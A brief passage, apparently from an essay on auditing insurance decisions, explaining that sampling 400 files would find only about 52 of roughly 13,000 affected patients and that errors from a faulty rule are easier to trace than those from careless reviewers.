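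Checking the 400 sampled files would identify only about 52 of the roughly 13,000 patients affected. To compensate the others, the insurer would have to trace each error to its cause. As in Arkansas, this is easier when the cause is a faulty rule than when it is a careless reviewer.
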